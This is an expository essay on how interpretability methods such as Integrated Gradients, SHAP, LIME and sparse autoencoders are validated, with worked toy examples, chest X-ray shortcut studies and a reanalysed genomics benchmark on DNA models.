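# How interpretability methods are validated: disagreement, known structure, faithfulness and tiered evaluation

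## What does an interpretability method claim, and what would make it right?

An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an explanation of an AI model's output or internal workings. Developers design a neural network's training process, but training itself sets the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers inside the network. A doctor may want to know why the network flagged one X-ray and passed another, but nobody can read the weights as reasons. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for answering such questions, and validating a method means finding out whether its answers are correct.

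Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained to identify the hospital from the image alone was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images, and one of the clues it used was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

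To test whether the pneumonia classifiers exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the classifier's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The second classifier had learned, in good part, to recognise the hospital, and a correct explanation of its predictions would have to show that.

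### Five ways to score an input

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution. Features are parts of the input, such as pixels, words or laboratory values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction. Overlaying these numbers on an image produces a heatmap, or saliency map. Below, f is the model's output (say, its pneumonia score), x is the input and xᵢ is its i-th feature.

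The plain gradient measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel and took its size:

scoreᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

This amounts to approximating the network near this one image with a linear function and reading off the slopes. It takes very little computation, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it produced the whole output.

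Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input x′, a reference such as a black image. The procedure walks in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, typically in 20 to 300 steps, takes the gradient at each step, averages, and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-feature example, the feature gets its full credit of 1. A different baseline can give different scores, which is one reason attributions disagree.

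Shapley values come from game theory, where they split a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods under this idea and named the result SHAP. Let v(S) be the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set S are known. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, credit each with the change it brings on arrival, and repeat for every possible order:

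scoreᵢ = average over all orders of [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

With d features, the exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which is too many for most inputs, so software usually estimates the result from samples. Someone also has to decide how to represent an "unknown" feature, for instance by filling in its value from other patients' data.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model around one prediction. For an image it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for a linear formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey, that keeps this sum small:

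Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on are the scores. LIME keeps only a few patches so that a person can understand them.

The last approach is to remove one feature and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed:

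scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Text and DNA have no obvious equivalent of a grey square, so researchers often swap one word or DNA letter for another and run the model again.

A toy classifier shows how these recipes are alike and how they differ. Let t be 1 if the metal token is in the picture, let s be 1 if there is a shadow on the lung, and let the pneumonia score be f = t + s − ts. The score is 1 if at least one sign is present and 0 otherwise. Take an X-ray with both signs and a baseline with neither.

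| Method | What the score measures | Token | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | effect of a tiny change | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | effect built up on the way from the baseline | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley values | average effect on arrival, over both orders | ½ | ½ |
| LIME | slope of the best nearby linear fit | 0 to ½, depending on the weights | 0 to ½, depending on the weights |
| Removing one feature | effect of losing that feature alone | 0 | 0 |

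Every number in the table is calculated correctly. Removing either the token or the shadow changes nothing, because the other keeps the score at 1. Removal therefore gives both features zero, even though together they account for the entire score. A user who reads the token's zero as "the model ignores the token" is concluding more than the method computed. Strictly, each method's claim is only the quantity in the middle column. Sarpong and Commey say that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that users need to see those assumptions next to the heatmap. I think the toy case supports them, though users of heatmaps generally want the larger claim about what the model relies on.

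### Looking inside the model

Attribution to the input doesn't show how the network got from pixels to score. To explain that, some researchers look for circuits, small sets of internal components and connections that carry out one behaviour. Their main tool is intervention. In ablation, they replace a component's activity with zeros or an average and see whether the behaviour survives. In patching, they copy in activity from a run on another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a language model that completes "the capital of France is". Researchers insert activity from a run on the same phrase about Italy, one component at a time, and look for the places where the answer shifts from Paris to Rome. This locates what differs between the two runs but not what they share, such as the fact that the answer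 is a city. For the X-ray network, a circuit claim might be that a few units detect the token and pass a signal on to the pneumonia score. If that is right, silencing those units should remove the token's influence.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this. An SAE is a second, small network trained on the activity of the first. Its encoder turns the activity at some layer into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activity as a sum of the few dictionary entries whose numbers are not zero. These entries are also called features, although they are patterns of internal activity and not parts of the input. Researchers name an entry, for example "metal token", by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The implied claim is that the model itself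 works with something like that entry. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activity inside GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with its reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Five things "right" can mean

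Someone who runs one of these methods on the pneumonia network and calls the resulting heatmap right may mean only that another method gives the same picture. Agreement is easy to check, but it can give false reassurance. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a 2024 benchmark, includes two kinds of heatmap for one classifier: a fine-grained one from gradients and a coarser one from Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Both marked the lower lungs, as a doctor would hope. The finer map also marked monitor wires, tubing and annotations on the film, which the classifier may be using as shortcuts. Anyone who trusted only the overlap would have missed these marks, which were the most useful warning.

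They may mean that the heatmap makes sense to a radiologist. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. If the X-ray network's score depends on the metal token in the corner of the image, a heatmap that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights only the token is faithful, but people would find it implausible because it looks like a software fault.

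*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports heatmaps of this odd-looking sort. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the letters or tokens that label the left and right sides of the body. To test whether the classifiers used these markers, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the reverse swap lowered them. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the heatmaps were faithful on this point at least, even though they looked wrong.

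A heatmap shows which part of an image a network used, but people have to infer why. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner or of image processing were apparently present across most of the image. A network could therefore use the lung area to recognise the hospital. A heatmap highlighting the lungs would then be accurate, but a radiologist who concluded from it that the network was recognising disease would be wrong.

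Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. Their example is a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator gets better at sounding like a person explaining a decision, but nothing guarantees that its explanations have any connection to how the model reached that decision.

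"Right" can also mean that the output matches known structure, a pattern or mechanism that somebody has established independently. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features each prediction relied on, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. This test depends on accurate knowledge of the model itself. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia may not use the lungs, even though doctors know that pneumonia shows there. If a method doesn't highlight the lungs, the fault may therefore lie with the classifier rather than the method.

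Finally, an explanation may be useful, meaning that it helps someone do a job better. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies from 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that explanations help people catch this kind of error, where a person immediately knows that snow is irrelevant, but weaker evidence for cases where nobody knows what to expect. More trust would be little evidence of usefulness by itself. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites research in which people accepted predictions more readily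 when an explanation came with them, often without examining the explanation.

### Why checking is hard

Researchers grade a pneumonia classifier by comparing its output with diagnoses. To grade an explanation of the classifier, they would need the correct explanation, and nobody has one for an ordinary trained network. Anyone with access to the model can print out every weight and repeat every calculation, but there is no trustworthy translation of all that into reasons a person can follow, which the method being tested is meant to produce.

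A strange heatmap may therefore come from a flaw in the model or a flaw in the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the heatmap cannot tell whether the model's logic is sound, the explanation is faithful, both, or neither. Changing the input and observing the output adds a third possible cause, because the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the three causes.

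They instead wrote down axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, such as completeness, and derived the method from them. But reasonable lists of axioms lead to different methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only solution, within a broad class, that meets their three conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the unique choice under theirs. Other researchers later found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Still, for a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan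 and colleagues themselves called a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Axioms can rule out badly behaved formulas, but they cannot show that a particular network relied on a metal token.

That takes evidence from the network that could have contradicted the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which deals with explanations written as ordinary sentences, explicitly requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. It also follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a check yields a grade instead of a simple pass. The marker swap could have refuted the explanation it tested. If the random patches had moved the predicted odds just as much, DeGrave and colleagues would have had no grounds for singling out the markers.

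## What did a systematic test on models of DNA find?

DNA is a string made up of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to it at particular places and increase or decrease the activity of nearby genes. Each prefers its own short pattern of letters, called a motif. Biologists worked out many of these motifs without neural networks, so explanations of DNA models can be checked against known structure, which is scarce for chest X-rays. If a network predicts that a certain protein binds somewhere in a stretch of DNA, a good explanation should point to that protein's motif, and a computer can check whether it does for thousands of sequences.

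Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran this check and two others on models that predict the binding of five proteins. In *Position*, their paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they argue that genomics researchers trust explanations because of a few good-looking examples, and they propose guidelines tiered by effort. Their evidence is a survey of published papers and this experiment.

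### What the survey counted

Zhou and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers whose abstracts mentioned interpretability, genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575 from 2010 to 2025. In 86% of them, researchers had used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, in which someone judged by eye whether the highlighted regions made sense. Most of the others compared the explanations with indirect evidence, such as maps of where proteins bind, or with synthetic data. Only 2.81% included laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successes, and the researchers typically didn't say whether they had looked at other cases or whether any had failed.

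A Google language model, gemini-3-flash-preview, extracted the data from the full texts of all 3,575 papers, guided by ten worked examples, and then reviewed each paper again to correct its own answers. One of the three researchers checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand. The model's answers matched the researcher's for 100% of these papers on the number of methods, 96% on the type of validation, 97% on the number of successes and 99% on whether the paper reported a failure.

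The 86% figure therefore looks reliable. The 2.81% figure is less certain, because it represents about 100 of the 3,575 papers. A random sample of 100 papers would contain about three of them, and the 4% disagreement on that question is larger than the figure itself. Laboratory tests would still be rare if the true share were twice as high.

The count of successes is harder to interpret. The language model was told to count individual examples, and to record zero if a paper gave only aggregate statistics. A paper with three illustrations and a full statistical evaluation would count as having three successes, the same as a paper with only three illustrations. So the survey establishes that authors show few examples, but not how often they picked the flattering ones. The search also went beyond DNA models to include work on proteins and gene expression, and one of its terms, "attention mechanism",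 names a component of many networks as well as a way of explaining them.

### Five proteins, three models, five methods

Zhou and colleagues chose proteins that should be easy or hard test cases for known reasons. CTCF and MAX were the positive controls, with strong motifs that any valid method should find. The researchers included SP1 and TBP to detect shortcuts. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T near the starts of genes, so a network might recognise the general mix of letters and ignore the motif. GATA1's motif is hard to pinpoint because it is short and variable.

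The sequences came from ENCODE, a public catalogue of functional DNA. Positive examples were stretches where laboratory experiments had detected binding, and negative examples were other stretches of the genome with no detected binding. The dataset had about 289,000 sequences for training and 11,500 for testing. All the test sequences came from chromosome 9, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

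They fine-tuned three existing DNA models with quite different architectures on this task: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). NTv3 did best, with an accuracy of 85% to 95% depending on the protein.

Two of the five interpretability methods were Integrated Gradients and LIME. A third, in silico mutagenesis, adapts the removal of one feature to DNA by swapping one letter for another. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the real sequence with its activity on a reference sequence and passes the difference back, layer by layer, to the input. The fifth, the Categorical Jacobian, changes the letter at one position and measures how the model's predictions of the letters at other positions shift. Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects to get one score per position. Unlike the other methods' scores, this one reflects how strongly a position is tied to the rest of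 the sequence, not how much it contributed to the prediction of binding.

### How far the methods agreed

The first check compared the methods with each other. For every test sequence, Zhou and colleagues ranked the positions by the absolute value of each method's scores and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings. The correlation is 1 if two methods put the positions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Averaged over all models and proteins, the highest correlation was 0.373, between in silico mutagenesis and LIME. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian was −0.021.

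These numbers are low, but the measure is harsh. The sequences are 512 letters long, and the motifs take up 10 to 19 of them. If most of the other letters hardly matter to the model, two methods can agree about the motif and still have a low correlation because they rank hundreds of unimportant positions differently.

The researchers therefore also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The best pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, averaged 0.494, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that methods agree on fewer than half of the positions they rate most important. This misreads the index. If two lists of 20 share m positions, they contain 40 − m different positions altogether, so

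Jaccard index = m / (40 − m)

Two methods that share ten of their 20 positions have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. A value of 0.494 means that the two methods shared about 13. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a reanalysis of the study, Han and Kim (2026) calculated that two random lists would share less than one position on average, with an index of about 0.020. The best pair therefore agreed rather well, but the other pairs agreed less.

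The main finding still holds after this correction. The methods agreed only weakly in each model and for each protein, including CTCF, the easiest. On one CTCF sequence, Integrated Gradients put almost all of its score on a single sharp peak, while LIME spread its scores over the whole sequence. Researchers who use only one method, as in 86% of the surveyed papers, could not notice such a disagreement.

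### Masking the important letters

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is right, so the second check tested the methods against the models themselves. In the deletion test, Zhou and colleagues replaced letters with N, the standard symbol for an unknown letter, starting with the highest-scoring position, and tracked the predicted probability of binding. If a method has found the letters that the model relies on, the probability should drop quickly. In the insertion test, they started with a sequence of all Ns and restored the highest-scoring letters first, which should make the probability rise quickly. The area under the probability curve summarises each result, with a small area being good for deletion and a large one for insertion.

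For CTCF on NTv3, in silico mutagenesis produced the steepest drop in the prediction, followed by LIME and Integrated Gradients, while DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian produced the slowest drops. The differences appeared within the first 20 to 50 letters. Across all five proteins, Integrated Gradients usually had the best deletion areas, but they varied widely between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the deletion areas of all five methods were close to 1.0, so the prediction hardly changed whichever method was used to choose the letters. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that none of the methods reliably identifies what drives those predictions.

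This kind of curve is informative only if the model treats N as missing evidence. Han and Kim trained their own classifiers for the same five proteins, using HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2, and tested them on sequences of only Ns. The CTCF classifier returned a binding probability of 0.596, so it classified a blank sequence as a binding site. When they masked letters in the order given by Integrated Gradients, the average probability fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 letters, then rose to 0.767 after 128. Masking 32 letters in random order lowered it more than Integrated Gradients did, to 0.401. The MAX classifier gave the blank sequence a probability of 0.032, and its curve makes sense. Zhou and colleagues used different classifiers, and the CTCF curves on NTv3 did separate the methods, so their results may not have the same problem.

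Masking causes a further problem for DNABERT-2, because the model reads DNA in chunks of several letters and a masked letter breaks up its chunk. Han and Kim found that masking 20 letters raised the average number of chunks from 111.5 to 142.3, so the model receives a sequence that is divided differently as well as incomplete. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) avoided this problem by masking whole chunks in DNABERT-2 and single letters in the comparison network, while keeping the total number of masked letters equal.

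### Finding the binding site

The third check used the known sites. For a site L letters long, Zhou and colleagues took the L consecutive letters with the highest total score and calculated the fraction that lay on the site. On NTv3, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For MAX and GATA1, the medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, although the Categorical Jacobian's was near zero on GATA1. For SP1 and TBP, the great majority of sequences scored close to zero with all five methods. The MAX result is awkward because any valid method was supposed to succeed on MAX.

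The sites came from *UniBind* (Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues, 2021), a database built from about 10,000 binding experiments. Each experiment narrows binding down to a region of a few hundred letters. Software then searches that region for a good match to the protein's motif near the point of strongest signal, and keeps at most one. The sites are therefore predictions with good experimental support, although Zhou and colleagues call them experimentally validated. If a region has a second, unlisted site and the model uses that one, a method that correctly finds it scores zero.

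The test also includes fewer sequences with known sites than the study's total of 88,818. That total includes the training data, while Zhou and colleagues describe the overlap check as covering test sequences. Han and Kim found only 65 SP1 sites in their own held-out set.

An overlap of 0.2 means little until one knows what a blind guess would score. Han and Kim worked this out for a sequence of N letters. A stretch of L letters can start in N − L + 1 places. Unless the site is at the very edge, its fractional overlaps with all those stretches add up to L, so the average is

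chance overlap = L / (N − L + 1)

For CTCF, with L = 19 and N = 512, this gives 19/494, or 0.038. Guesses near the middle of the sequence are more often right, because Zhou and colleagues centred their sequences on the strongest signal and UniBind is more likely to include sites close to it. Allowing for this roughly doubles the chance level.

Han and Kim read the overlaps off Zhou and colleagues' published plot and divided them by each of the two chance levels. They also measured the overlap for Integrated Gradients on their own classifiers.

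| Protein | Site length | Chance overlap | Published overlap ÷ chance | Published overlap ÷ centre-weighted chance | Overlap in Han and Kim's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.038 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 0.586 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.020 | 15.4 | 6.2 | 0.339 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.022 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 0.502 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.030 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.009 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.030 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.013 |

Readings from a plot are rough, and Han and Kim's captions are inconsistent about whose models the last column describes. That column can't come from the published plot, because their reading for GATA1 works out at about 0.29. Both sets of numbers divide the proteins in the same way. The methods find CTCF, MAX and GATA1 sites far more often than chance, and SP1 and TBP sites about as often as chance. They do as well on GATA1, the supposedly hard case, as on the positive controls. The GATA1 site isn't especially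 short either, at 11 letters in the annotations compared with the 6 or so that Zhou and colleagues mention.

The order of the top three proteins is not reliable. When Han and Kim trained the GATA1 classifier five times, the chance-corrected overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, while the classifier's performance barely changed. The gap between the top three proteins and the other two is much larger than the variation between these runs. Han and Kim also point out that Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing scores with a random baseline in their guidelines but give no such baseline for site overlap.

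### When a missed site is the right answer

The most striking failures in the study involve SP1 and TBP. Whether the methods are to blame depends on what the models were doing, as a simple hypothetical model shows. It adds 1 for every G or C in its input, subtracts 1 for every A or T, and predicts binding if the total is above zero. An input with 307 Gs and Cs and 205 As and Ts scores 102, so the model predicts binding.

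Even perfect methods would fail all three checks. A perfect explanation would give every letter a score of +1 or −1, so ignoring the sign, as Zhou and colleagues did, leaves all 512 letters tied. If two perfect methods broke the tie at random, their rankings would be unrelated and their top-20 lists would share less than one position on average. Masking letters in a random order would remove those scored +1 and those scored −1 in proportion, so the model would usually still predict binding with only 100 letters left, and the deletion area would be close to 1. Even if the masking started with the Gs and Cs, the prediction wouldn't change for the first 101 letters. The highest-scoring stretch would cover the binding site only by luck.

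There is good evidence that some real classifiers behave a little like this. Han and Kim shuffled the positive sequences in a way that preserves the count of every pair of neighbouring letters but breaks up the motifs. The shuffled sequences still scored higher than genuine negatives, by 0.635 for SP1 and 0.724 for TBP. Completely random sequences scored 0.946 for SP1 and 0.983 for TBP, higher than the real binding sequences (0.917 and 0.745). A simple classifier given only how often short runs of letters occurred, not where, came within 0.1 of the full model's AUC for both proteins, but the gap was 0.319 for CTCF. Han and Kim conclude that the methods missed the motif for SP1 and TBP because the models weren't using it.

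A model's high accuracy does not guarantee good explanations. Han and Kim's HyenaDNA classifiers had an average AUC between 0.90 and 0.97 on all five proteins, including the two whose sites Integrated Gradients could not find. Zhou and colleagues say that accuracy and the quality of explanations need separate evaluation, and that explanations of a model using a shortcut would highlight the shortcut. But they also cite their models' accuracy as assurance that the models had learned meaningful patterns.

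The choice of negative examples can create such shortcuts. Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, trained models to recognise active stretches of DNA. They found that a widely used program for selecting negatives didn't supply enough matches for positives rich in G and C, even on its strictest setting, so the models learned to use the share of G and C instead of more specific patterns. Zhou and colleagues say they matched their negatives by chromosome and length, but don't mention the mix of letters. Han and Kim did match it, and the share of G and C alone then gave an AUC of at most 0.569. Their classifiers must therefore have used something subtler, such as the frequency of particular short runs of letters.

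However, the shortcut doesn't fully explain the methods' failures. The MAX classifier also gave high scores to shuffled and random sequences, yet Integrated Gradients found the MAX site well above chance, so a model can respond to both the general mix of letters and the motif. In the SP1 and TBP sequences, Han and Kim found that masking the letters Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the prediction by over one standard deviation more than masking random letters did. The method had therefore found some of the letters that mattered more to the prediction, although they were not at the annotated site.

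The shortcut is also less well established for NTv3, the model behind the main published results. Han and Kim didn't test it. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) compared five DNA models with plain counts of six-letter runs on 57 classification tasks. The counts did better than HyenaDNA on 40 tasks and DNABERT-2 on 44, but better than NTv3 on only 13. They then rearranged the sequences while keeping every six-letter count the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, NTv3's score fell by 0.143, compared with 0.063 for HyenaDNA and 0.024 for DNABERT-2, so NTv3 made the most use of letter order. Civale and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, however, and the fine-tuned versions that Zhou and colleagues used may have learned to use the sequences differently.

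One published NTv3 result also fits the shortcut poorly. In the imaginary model, restoring a hundred or so letters would usually bring the prediction back, so the insertion test should go well. But Zhou and colleagues found that insertion went markedly worse for SP1 than for the other proteins.

For SP1 and TBP, then, the three checks can't distinguish a method that misses the motif from a model that never used it, and a few of the misses may come from sites that UniBind doesn't list. Zhou and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would be to replace only the annotated site with other letters and run the model again. If the prediction fell much further than after a change of the same length elsewhere, the model was using the site and the methods should have found it. If the prediction didn't fall, a heatmap that didn't highlight the site would be correct.

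## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

The methods that Zhou and colleagues compared on DNA agreed only weakly, and agreement is also weak on loan applications, news stories and photographs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named the problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

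The interviewees worried when two explanations had different top features (21 of the 25), gave a feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). One recalled a loan denial where one method scored a past bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another scored it as a reason against. Different raw scores did not bother the interviewees, and all but one said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable.

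Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them use only the k features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | fraction of the k top features that are on both lists |
| Rank agreement | fraction that are on both lists in the same position |
| Sign agreement | fraction that are on both lists with the same sign |
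| Signed rank agreement | fraction that are on both lists with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between two rankings of a chosen set of features |
| Pairwise rank agreement | fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP, Gradient×Input and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula, Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The four datasets were COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, seven features), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, 20 features), a collection of news sentences, and photographs. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much,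 so sampling noise doesn't account for the results.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. On news sentences, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

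Some of the higher scores mean less than they seem to. The main COMPAS comparison used the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Random lists share 3.6 features on average, which gives an agreement of 0.71.

The disagreements also followed a pattern on the two tabular datasets. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributed to it.

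In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreement in their own work. Twelve of them either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86% comes from these 12 out of 14 people, so it is only a rough estimate for the profession.

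### One function, several correct answers

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, f = max(x₁, x₂), and the input is (3, 1). The output is 3.

| Method | Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing one feature | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
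| Shapley values | (0, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount, and a small change in x₂ does nothing, so the gradient is (1, 0). Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), x₁ is larger than x₂, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise from 0 to 3 to x₁. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 2, to 1. Shapley values average each input's contribution over both orders in which the inputs can be introduced. If x₁ is introduced first, it raises the output to 3 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ is introduced first, it raises the output to 1 and x₁ adds the other 2.

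With a baseline of (0, 2), the output rises only from 2 to 3. Over the first half of the straight line from baseline to input, x₂ is larger, and the output falls with it from 2 to 1.5. Over the second half, x₁ is larger, and the output rises with it from 1.5 to 3. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5, and in this case the Shapley calculation gives the same result.

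Every row is correct, and the rows agree perfectly by Krishna and colleagues' ranking measures because x₁ always has the larger score. But depending on which row they read, someone could conclude that x₂ had no effect on the output, raised it, or lowered it.

### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that fix what a method measures, although few methods involve all five:

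- **Value function:** what it means for a feature to be absent.
- **Reference:** the baseline, or what the input is compared with.
- **Path:** the route from the baseline to the input.
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as neighbours of the real one.
- **Conservation rule:** what quantity stays constant as a method passes scores back through the network.

Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 2) changed the sign of x₂'s score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ even when they share the baseline (0, 0), because they take different paths from it to the input. Integrated Gradients changes both numbers together along the diagonal. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time, which gives scores of (3, 0) in one order and (2, 1) in the other, and then averages them.

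The choice of value function can change the scores. Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (3, 1), in equal numbers. The average output is 1.5, which leaves 1.5 to divide between the features at (3, 1). An interventional value function fills in an unknown feature with values from the data, regardless of the known feature's value, and gives Shapley values of (1.25, 0.25). A conditional value function uses only values that occur together with the known feature. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 3, so either feature alone determines the output and each scores 0.75. Both versions have a drawback. The interventional one runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (0, 1). The conditional one can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, because that feature carries information about another. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

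LIME's result depends on how far its altered inputs spread. If normally distributed noise keeps them close to (3, 1), x₁ is almost always larger than x₂ and the fitted slopes are (1, 0). If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, x₂ is larger in about a quarter of the altered inputs, and the slopes are roughly 0.76 and 0.24.

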